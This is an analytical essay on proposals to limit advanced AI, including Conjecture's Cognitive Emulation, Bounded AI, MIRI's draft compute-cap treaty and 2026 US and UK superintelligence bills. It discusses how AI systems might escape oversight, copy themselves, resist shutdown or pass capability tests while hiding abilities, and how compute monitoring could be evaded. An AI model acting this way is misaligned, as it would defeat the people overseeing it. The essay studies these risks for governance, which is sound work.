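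Conjecture chose human level as its bound because laws and institutions already assume human limits. An employer has a fair idea of how much damage one employee can do, but nobody has a similar idea for AGI. Under Conjecture's test, systems were not true emulations if replacing an organisation's human staff with them would drastically change its behaviour. Conjecture claimed only that people know the conditions under which human thinking works tolerably well, not that humans are naturally safe.

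Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described a product consisting of a library of automated procedures for human-level tasks. The procedures would use language models sparingly and keep a person in charge. The design excluded autonomous agents and unlimited scaling. Conjecture conceded that such systems would be less powerful than superintelligence and said this was intentional. It expected the remaining risk to come mainly from people misusing them.

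Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, explained more concretely how a system could become more capable and remain readable. Their example was Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs called "skills". The network never acts in the game directly, and new skills can reuse old ones. People can read every skill, so a supervisor could check it before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards. But the library can become hard to follow as it grows. Voyager's began with sensible programs such as "craftChest.js" and ended up with "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js", and a supervisor would struggle with thousands of programs like the second.

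Readable skills limit what the system does, but the model that writes them is still GPT-4, whose limits nobody has demonstrated. To limit the model itself, Leahy and Alfour proposed "Empty Language Models". Developers would first train a model on patterns without facts, then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. This could provide the guarantee Miotti asked for, that a model has learned no chemistry. But Leahy and Alfour said a true Empty Language Model was too expensive for them to develop. They worked on adjusting existing models instead, and admitted that nobody can know everything those models already contain.

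### Objections to Cognitive Emulation

Limiting AI to human level is an incomplete bound because it doesn't limit speed or the number of copies. A reader of *Cognitive Emulation* pointed out that an employer can get one human mind at human speed by hiring somebody. A thousand emulations running 1,000 times faster would be a very different system, doing a million years of thinking in a year. Conjecture's limit on the kind of reasoning would therefore also need a resource bound on copies and speed, which its post did not include.

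Another reader, a moderately good chess player, doubted that human reasoning is as readable as Conjecture needed. He wrote that most of his good moves come from an intuition he trained by playing and solving puzzles but cannot explain. Conjecture had acknowledged in a footnote that much human intuition is Magic too. An emulation may need to copy this intuition to play chess well, but it would then copy some of the opacity too.

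Most of the criticism concerned competition. Conjecture itself called its method a slower path to AGI. It compared emulation to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a great deal of specialised human work, and the faster approach to the later AlphaZero, which was simpler in design and far stronger. One critic thought emulation resembled methods that AI researchers had tried, with poor results, before neural networks became dominant.

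A more sympathetic reader guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary methods would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. He complained that Conjecture had not said how anyone would gain the missing time. He also thought finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A year later, Leahy (2024) reported in *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, that it had 20 employees. These were rough guesses, but even if the reader was wrong by half, Conjecture would still have finished too late on his timetable.

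### Mateusz's definition of Bounded AI

In March 2025, Mateusz asked what options would remain if both slowing AI down and solving alignment looked hopeless, though he did not claim that they were. He proposed avoiding the unbounded, unstoppable optimisers Shimi describes and building systems whose effects people can limit and interrupt.

A Bounded AI can have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain, where they obey constraints that prevent serious damage. Mateusz uses "large" to mean powerful enough to provide the benefits of superintelligence. He contrasts Bounded AI with unbounded AI, the kind of system ControlAI would forbid.

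Mateusz imagines a space with a separate scale for every ability. Some combinations of abilities make a catastrophe possible, and others are enough to provide most of the benefits people want from superintelligence. Between the two he hopes to find a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are useful enough but not dangerous, though he calls its existence a conjecture. A system in this zone would be excellent at a few things and poor at others. If developers are unsure whether a system is inside it, he wants stronger evidence that people can interrupt the system in time.

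Unlike Karnofsky's tools, a Bounded AI may act on its own within its domain. This reduces the commercial pressure to turn tools into agents, because buyers already have an agent.

### A laboratory assistant as a test case

Mateusz wants developers to answer two questions about each system, both for its domain and for the world outside it: how large can its effects be, and can people interrupt them? One of his examples is a drug-discovery assistant that reads the scientific literature, plans computer searches for promising molecules, and designs and runs laboratory tests. He lists its safeguards without sorting them under the two questions, but they fit as follows.

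| | Limits on effects | Ways to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | Tests only in glassware or on organoids, which are small laboratory-grown models of organs; a search that favours molecules similar to drugs already tested | A trustworthy person or non-AI program assesses each experiment before it starts |
| Outside the laboratory | No skill at persuading people, and no computer engineering skill that would let it copy itself elsewhere | Long trials on animals and people before any patient receives a drug |

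An inspector could fairly easily confirm that the equipment won't start without a signature, but keeping this approval step would be harder. If the assistant proposes 500 experiments a day and a chemist needs five minutes to check each, the checking would take about 42 hours, or a full day's work for five chemists, and the company would soon want to automate it. Mateusz allows this if the checker is not an AI, but ordinary software can only catch hazards that somebody has thought to program in.

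The absence of abilities is the hardest thing to demonstrate. Mateusz says developers need not teach a drug-research model about politics or society, though he admits enforcing this might require better governance of AI. But the assistant also has to browse the internet and understand human writing, and a developer who started from an ordinary language model would have to remove much of its knowledge about people. Tests could not prove that the developer had succeeded, as with the general agent in the permit example.

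Mateusz lists a stranger proposal that avoids some of this problem, though he does not necessarily mean it seriously. Developers would train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate the scientific AI's answers into English, but only if they concerned medical research. If the scientific AI escaped, it would struggle to manipulate people online, and any modern text in Sumerian would arouse suspicion. An inspector could check the language of the training data without understanding the network.

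Mateusz forbids the assistant abilities related to manipulation and escape, but not knowledge of poisons. That knowledge would be hard to forbid because the assistant needs to recognise harmful molecules to avoid them. He calls a domain "high-risk" when its useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones, and gives medical research as an example. So his bounds might prevent the assistant from harming people by itself, but a malicious owner could still use it to look for a poison.

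The method also depends on knowing a domain well enough to recognise trouble early. For this reason Mateusz excludes automated alignment research as a whole, though he would allow AI to do the parts that people can reliably check. Conjecture hoped to use its bounded systems for alignment research, so the two proposals differ on one of the most valuable potential uses of a bounded system.

### Whether a profitable substitute could end the race

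Mateusz thinks companies race to AGI partly because they see it as the best way to get the benefits of superintelligence. If somebody showed that bounded systems could provide those benefits with little loss of short-term profit, "race to AGI" might stop being the industry's main way of thinking about progress. He gives AlphaFold as evidence that a bounded system can be valuable.

He also pointed out that models with general knowledge still lacked general competence. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, and companies had to do a lot of work to fit a language model into their business. This suggested that developers could raise some abilities without raising all of them. But these observations were of models available in early 2025, and Mateusz warned that the gap might close soon. Agents had spread widely by 2026, so the difficulty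 of deploying general models offered much less protection.

AlphaFold is also weak evidence for displacement, because the race to AGI continued after its great success. A drug company can buy a bounded laboratory assistant while its investors also fund an AGI company, because profits from the assistant don't make AGI less attractive. A bounded product would reduce demand for general systems mainly where buyers care most that failures are predictable, as a hospital does with a surgical robot.

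A commenter on the post objected that if the world could refrain from building stronger AI just because it already had valuable systems, it would be too reasonable to be rushing ahead in the first place. He added that convincing the leading laboratories would not be enough, because as knowledge spread, many others would become able to build a powerful unaligned AI, and one of them would.

Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available and widely used, and that it might be possible to change this, though he did not claim it would be easy. This is a fair answer to the commenter's first point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects AGI to be worth 100 to its economy. With no alternative, forbidding AGI costs 100. If bounded systems provide 80 of that, the prohibition costs only 20, and the government might accept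 it even if it is no wiser than before.

The reply does not address developers who continue anyway, who would still gain the remaining 20 and an advantage over everyone who had stopped. The commenter thought it better to use a bounded system for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI, and Mateusz agreed with something in that direction. But the commenter doubted that anyone yet knows how to make an AI excellent at one difficult field without making it able to reason about seizing power. If the commenter is right, a system strong enough for the pivotal act would probably lie outside the Goldilocks Zone.

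### The need for a ban, and the position by 2026

Cognitive Emulation would need a ban on superintelligence or an equally effective agreement. In 2023, one reader asked whether Conjecture expected lawmakers to prohibit competing methods. Leahy and Alfour came close to answering in December 2024, when they wrote that their roadmap assumed people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. They referred readers to *A Narrow Path* for the policy that would bring this about. Another reader thought the human limit itself could become a law, barring AI from doing anything that an employer couldn't pay a person to do. Such a law would be easy to understand, but its enforcers would again need a way to demonstrate the limit.

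Developers can build and sell Bounded AI without a ban on unbounded systems. Mateusz suggests that governments could require developers in high-risk domains to specify a system's limits and safeguards, which would be a bounded-operation rule for those domains only. But preventing a catastrophe from unbounded systems would require every capable developer to accept limits, and Mateusz himself says a failure to coordinate is the obvious way his idea could fail. This is a problem because the proposal is meant for a world in which slowing AI down looks hopeless, and a ban would probably look hopeless there too. Bounded AI can avoid this problem only if good substitutes for unbounded systems make governments noticeably more willing to act.

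By the end of 2024, Conjecture had made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases in its roadmap, although it said it had already done a fair amount of work on it. The first phase was Tactics, a platform that helps programmers build applications on existing language models. In the same month as the roadmap, Conjecture published tutorials on using Tactics to make a simple text game and a small web application. Tactics was a sensible product for a small company, but it made it easier to use the general models that Cognitive Emulation was supposed to replace.

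Bounded AI began as a research idea, and Mateusz left open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists, how large it is and how to measure it. The race he hoped to end was still going on in 2026. He had suggested writing software as one of the domains for a bounded agent, provided the agent could not improve itself or deliberately introduce security flaws. By 2026, AI companies were using their coding agents to help develop the next generation of models.

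## MIRI's draft treaty: a compute limit meant as a halt

Bounded AI depends on developers showing where a system's abilities end. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, do not want safety to wait until someone learns how to do that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would limit the computation developers may use for training, whatever they can prove about the resulting system. The treaty would also track AI chips and ban research that makes training more efficient. The MIRI team calls this a halt and expects it to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, which may take decades. A 2026 conference version of the paper presents the draft as an example of how the prohibition in the October 2025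 statement, which Tegmark and Ball debated, could work in practice.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what systems can do but, like Miotti and Tegmark, they think nobody can confidently predict that before training. They would therefore limit compute, which an inspector can count, rather than ask developers for proof.

Counting compute also avoids the need to test for superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No regulator could safely run such a test, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It doesn't separately prohibit AGI, but the team expects AGI to arrive before superintelligence and wants to stop progress before any AGI can automate AI research.

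### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The developer would in effect need a permit, but would not have to show what the finished model cannot do. Even a perfect demonstration of the model's limits would not entitle the developer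 to go above 10^24 FLOP.

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times MIRI's limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it was the first of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were close to the frontier in 2025 but much cheaper to train, took four to five times the limit. Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's.

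Companies could keep running the models they already had. Many have public weights, so the MIRI team thinks nobody could stop people from using them, but governments could prevent large modifications. The 10^23 limit on further training would be 0.5% of the computation originally used to train GPT-4. As drafted, this limit applies to a single run, so negotiators would probably need to specify that successive runs on the same model count together.

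Distillation may be another gap. The MIRI draft has no equivalent of Aguirre's counting rule, so a developer might transfer much of an old model's ability to a new one without exceeding the limit. The agency could prevent this by keeping distillation off its list of approved techniques.

The draft treaty leaves old models running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by being run. They warned that if models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which is harder to monitor. Companies now use coding agents in that research, so a treaty signed today would need a new assessment of which old models are safe to leave in use.

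### Why the limit is 10^24

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI admits that any limit is a gamble, in this case that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins.

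One reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 chip could supply in just over a day. He argued that a good plan should not depend on such a limit, because enforcing it would be impractical. If his figure is right, Aguirre's caps would fail too, and only some other kind of control would help.

Another reader expected politicians to find the limit absurdly low. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies the term "frontier model" only above 10^26. He suspected that lawmakers had chosen those figures for political feasibility. The MIRI team agreed, adding that its own focus had been safety. But the existing laws mostly impose duties on developers of large models, so their thresholds offer little guidance on where a ban should begin.

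*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, makes the more general objection that computation is a poor guide to both capability and risk. The MIRI team accepts that computation is only a proxy. A poor proxy is less of a problem for a halt than for a licensing system, since a limit set far too low mainly prevents some useful models from being built. It is still a serious problem if developers find ways to get dangerous abilities out of small training runs.

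### Finding the chips and inspecting them

The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre but could keep using them remotely. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

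A reader calculated that 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs, which use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and suggested allowing 64 chips instead. The MIRI team replied that their limit is 10^24 FLOP. This lower figure largely explains why they reached different conclusions. With 64 chips, a hidden developer could reach the limit in about six months.

Inspectors at declared facilities would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's account. With 2025 methods, training requires far faster connections between chips than inference does, so a facility with slow cables could run existing models but could not practically train large new ones. Chips whose use the agency could not verify would have to be switched off. The agency would also monitor chip factories, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries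 outside the treaty.

Existing chips are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned amount of compute in under 12 days. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken 100,000 to one million H100s into China. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the limit before anyone noticed, though breaking it once would not necessarily produce a superintelligence.

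A member that suspected cheating could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still rely on its intelligence services, and whistleblowers could seek asylum abroad.

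If these methods and economic sanctions failed, members could sabotage an offending data centre or attack it militarily, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The MIRI team states this openly because they think a clear threat will deter cheating. The threat is less credible between the two nuclear powers that matter most to the treaty than against a small country, so the veto over inspections is a serious weakness.

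### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues judge how fast a cap will weaken from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. In its article on the thresholds, MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster trend, but gives no figure.

If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years 10^24 FLOP can achieve what took g^t × 10^24 FLOP at the start. A training run at the cap can therefore match an initial run k times larger after ln k / ln g years. For a tenfold difference at the threefold rate, that is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The table also shows a sixfold rate, only to illustrate a faster trend.

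| Earlier training run | Multiple of the cap | Years at threefold | Years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at the threefold rate a developer could have matched it within MIRI's cap by about the end of 2025. These rates are averages, and a single invention can produce a larger gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

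The MIRI team set the cap low partly because they imagined the treaty starting a year or two later. At the threefold annual rate, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when they wrote, so the cap might allow a new model about as capable as DeepSeek-R1 from the first day.

The same progress weakens the rule on chips. If 16 H100s are the most that governments can safely leave unmonitored this year, the equivalent is about five next year and less than one after three years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the safe limit would fall to a single home computer in roughly four or five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

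### The ban on research

The team concludes that a cap on computation needs a ban on the research that erodes it. The treaty restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many places to avoid monitoring
- better manufacturing of AI chips and their components
- faster or more efficient chip designs

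The Coalition Technical Body would classify each restricted project as banned or controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. Members could not fund, publish, teach or otherwise assist banned research. The agency could extend the restrictions to other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Some of these might need so much less computation than today's neural networks that a cap would hardly affect them.

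To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where some of them worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. They expect most researchers to obey the law, because most want legal, respectable jobs.

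The MIRI team accepts that governments should not normally ban research, but argues that limiting only computation would let AI capabilities keep improving through better algorithms. They hope the research ban will do little damage outside AI, though it may have to be fairly broad within it.

The draft treaty's main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by a private citizen. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved. In a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, the government dropped its claim before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI ban would be harder to defend in court because it would cover a much larger field, where most of the basic methods are already published.

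Critics may also fear that a state able to track researchers and control all large computers will abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept the risk, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave one to 10 people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This is a strong reply to someone who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to someone who prefers Aguirre's caps, which also aim to prevent superintelligence and do not require officials to interview scientists.

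Like Aguirre's plan, MIRI's treaty would probably have to lower its caps over time. Suppose the research ban worked well but not perfectly, so that efficiency improved by only 30% a year. Developers would need only a tenth as much computation for the same result after almost nine years, and 1/190 as much after 20 years. The agency would therefore test models from the monitored band to see how much ability a given amount of computation was producing. Its head, the Director-General, could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree to keep the tighter limits.

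### Exceptions for narrow AI

Most narrow tools would not need an exception. Going by Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, one-fiftieth of the level at which a developer would have to report a training run.

For larger systems, the agency could authorise training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or allow runs in the monitored band by default. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities "deemed safe by the Director ...". The treaty also permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and industrial automation, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

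The Director-General would therefore decide which training runs qualified. A division of the agency with a representative from each member country would decide which research was allowed and answer researchers' questions. The United States and China could each veto either kind of decision. The veto would protect them from an overzealous agency, but it could let one of them block a rival's medical model for commercial reasons.

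The draft does not say what an applicant must show to prove that a system is narrow. Proving this is easy for a self-driving car but difficult for a system like Mateusz's laboratory assistant, which needs general abilities for a permitted purpose, drug discovery. To grant the assistant an exception, the Director-General would have to apply a task bound by judging whether its abilities stayed within medicine, and the draft leaves the standard of proof to that official's discretion.

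Scher and colleagues partly address this by proposing auditors for projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that the treaty clearly excludes obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

### How the halt could end

The treaty has no expiry date. The MIRI team suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The team would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to carry out the development. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

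No company could satisfy these conditions by itself, whereas under Tegmark's standard a single developer could in principle win approval with a good enough guarantee. Ending the halt would also take political agreement, because fundamental changes to the treaty need consensus in the Executive Council. The halt would continue if, for example, American scientists were satisfied but the Chinese government was not.

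A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would also remain open to sanctions and attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar pressure did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme. They mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

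## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

MIRI's team offered its treaty as one way to carry out the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and over 800 other prominent figures, according to a signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Signatories from across American politics include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 opinion piece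 for the British radio station LBC.

As with MIRI's treaty, no single developer could end this prohibition with a good safety case. The statement leaves legislators to decide who would judge whether scientists agree and which systems the prohibition covers. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that define the covered systems in quite different ways.

### Whether the American ban covers AGI

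Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely.

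Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

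With the word "match", the first definition would also ban AGI. But the press release of the same day describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", and later reports of the full bill use similar words. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the test as whether AI surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. Under that version, a system that only equaled people at everything would not meet the first definition.

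This gap may be narrower than it looks, because it depends on which people the system is compared with. Nobody is an expert in everything, so a system that only matched the best lawyer at law and the best chemist at chemistry would surpass every individual person. But a court that compared it with the best human in each field would find that it only matched them. "Most fields" is also a harder test to meet than "a broad range of domains or tasks". A developer could argue that a general model was still worse than people in most fields, but would find it harder to deny that the model matched them across a broad range of tasks.

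Like Aguirre's definition of a passive system, the phrase about easy modification stops a company from avoiding the ban by selling a very capable model without the scaffolding that would turn it into an agent. The second definition needs no comparison with human intelligence. But as with MIRI's definition, nobody could safely test whether a system meets it, so somebody would have to infer that from lesser abilities.

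### The pause and the new department

The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. According to The Standard, the House version covers "advanced" AI, generally meaning a system trained with at least 10^25 operations. GPT-4 took about twice that, so the pause would cover models of its size. In 2025, ControlAI proposed requiring a licence to train above the same threshold, but the American bill would at first allow nobody to exceed it.

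During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. People could presumably keep using models already on the market. Read literally, the rule against modification would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, so the final text would need an exception for repairs.

The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If that continues, the secretary would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two to keep covering systems of the same ability. A secretary who favoured the industry could raise it instead.

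The pause has no fixed end date and would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it consisted mostly of existing agencies. An AI department would have to compete with AI companies for specialists, and a president who disliked it could leave posts empty. The length of the pause would therefore depend on hiring and politics, and the pause could end without any progress in the science of controlling AI.

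After the pause, developers would move to a licensing system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deploying them. The department could inspect models before release and order a dangerous one to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Sanders and Casar also want it to monitor systems throughout their lives and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would provide independent advice.

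Supervising the removal of a model's ability to resist shutdown will be as difficult as checking a task bound, because a model may pass every test for that ability and still have it.

The sponsors compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could spend up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Other offenders could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets connected with the offence, which Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty".

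The summary contains no exemption for narrow tools, though most would not need one. AlphaFold used about one 50,000th of the computation that triggers the pause. But the developer of a very large model that only predicted the weather would still have to wait for the department and then apply for approval.

### Alex Sobel's definition by threat to the state

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026, two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill and, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, had help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in places from the bill Sobel introduced. But its definition of superintelligence is almost word for word the one that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes from Sobel's bill in *Lawmakers seek ban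 on 'superintelligent' AI*.

The British bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, evade, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence, so a system could outperform every expert in Britain and remain lawful as long as the authorities could still control it. A fairly crude AI that could shut down police communications across the country might fit the definition, although few people would call it superintelligent.

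Sobel's reasons for the bill fit this approach. He told Parliament that superintelligent AI would not be a tool, because it could improve and copy itself and resist shutdown. In a PoliticsHome article two months earlier, he argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would itself be a threat, including to the country that built it. On this view, a government cannot own such a system the way it owns a missile, so Britain would give up no military advantage by banning it.

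ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier amendment from Sobel that defined superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A prosecutor would have had to prove all three. The new bill is easier to apply because it drops the international stability criterion, which a British court would struggle to assess.

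### Precursors to superintelligence

ControlAI's draft does not rely on testing for superintelligence directly. It puts most of its detailed rules on "precursors", which people can observe earlier:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, and ministers must include computation among them. Companies that supply a large share of the country's AI computing would record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as they know, for what purpose. The draft sets no compute cap.
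- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. Ministers must list four of them: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or other resources, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The one that ministers must list is automated AI research.

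It would be an offence to work intentionally on building a superintelligence, or to recklessly risk building one. Deliberately producing a "material improvement" in one of the four skills would count as working towards superintelligence. If a developer produced such an improvement unintentionally, the court would have to presume that there was a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have.

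That presumption could affect far more systems than the definition of superintelligence. Companies want models to write better code, and a model that understands code well is usually better at breaking it. ControlAI anticipates this, since ministers would have to require developers to manage abilities likely to carry over into the four skills. Developers would also have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour during training.

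Under the clause on precautions, an improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" for the skill. The draft does not specify what the system should be compared with. A new model has no capacity when training begins, so on a literal reading almost any capable general model would show a material improvement, even one weaker than those already on sale. If courts instead compared it with the best existing model, companies could keep building general systems up to the current level of hacking skill but would run a legal risk by going beyond it.

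The rule on automated research is clearer, and improves on the equivalent condition in *A Narrow Path*. Critics of that plan had asked how much help programmers could take from a coding assistant. Under the bill, an AI may contribute to AI research if a person has specified or approved the objectives, designs and methods before each important stage. A programmer could ask an assistant to write a function, but a company could not leave an agent to choose its own experiments and train the next model overnight. The draft also forbids AI systems to design specialised AI chips with the same independence, although in 2024 Miotti was willing to let companies use AI to design chips.

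A person convicted of developing or operating a superintelligence, or of automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company would pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would also confiscate the model's weights, data and code, and normally have them destroyed.

Inspectors could enter business premises, test a system and forbid the company to watch. Ministers could order a company to stop work for up to six months, renewable, if they reasonably believed that a system's capabilities were approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no law. The government would also have to rehearse its response to a superintelligence every six months. This requirement builds on ControlAI's earlier idea of practising with a kill switch.

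The offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters might therefore still be covered if they ran their training in an American data centre.

### ControlAI's draft for Congress

ControlAI has also given congressional offices in both parties its own draft bill. In his LBC article, Miotti writes that the bill would prohibit developing superintelligence while letting other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. He contrasts it with proposals to "pace" all AI, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just endorsed. He thinks pacing would do nothing about the risk of extinction, because companies would still reach superintelligence, only later.

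Miotti's article describes the aim of the draft but doesn't give its legal definition of superintelligence, its penalties or any compute threshold. The article describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Miotti was writing for the public, so the draft may use different words. If the draft also defines superintelligence as uncontrollable, it will revive the argument over Tegmark's tools. A company could say that its system was controllable and therefore not a superintelligence, and the law would need to specify who had to prove that.

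The biggest difference from the Sanders–Casar bill seems to be the lack of a general pause. Miotti wants a ban that Republicans concerned about China could support, and it would be hard to win their votes for stopping all training above 10^25 operations until a new department opens. A ban without a pause is easier to defend politically, but it depends more on identifying a superintelligence, or its precursors, in time.

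### A ban by capability in place of a demonstrated bound

The Sanders–Casar summary and the British draft both define a forbidden capability, as Miotti does in describing the draft for Congress. Neither requires developers to demonstrate the limits of what their systems can do. ControlAI made "no unbounded AIs" a condition of its 2024 plan and included a weaker form of it in its 2025 briefs. The British draft retains a trace of this condition in its definition of an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". That definition resembles Miotti's category of found systems, but it only determines which systems the law covers.

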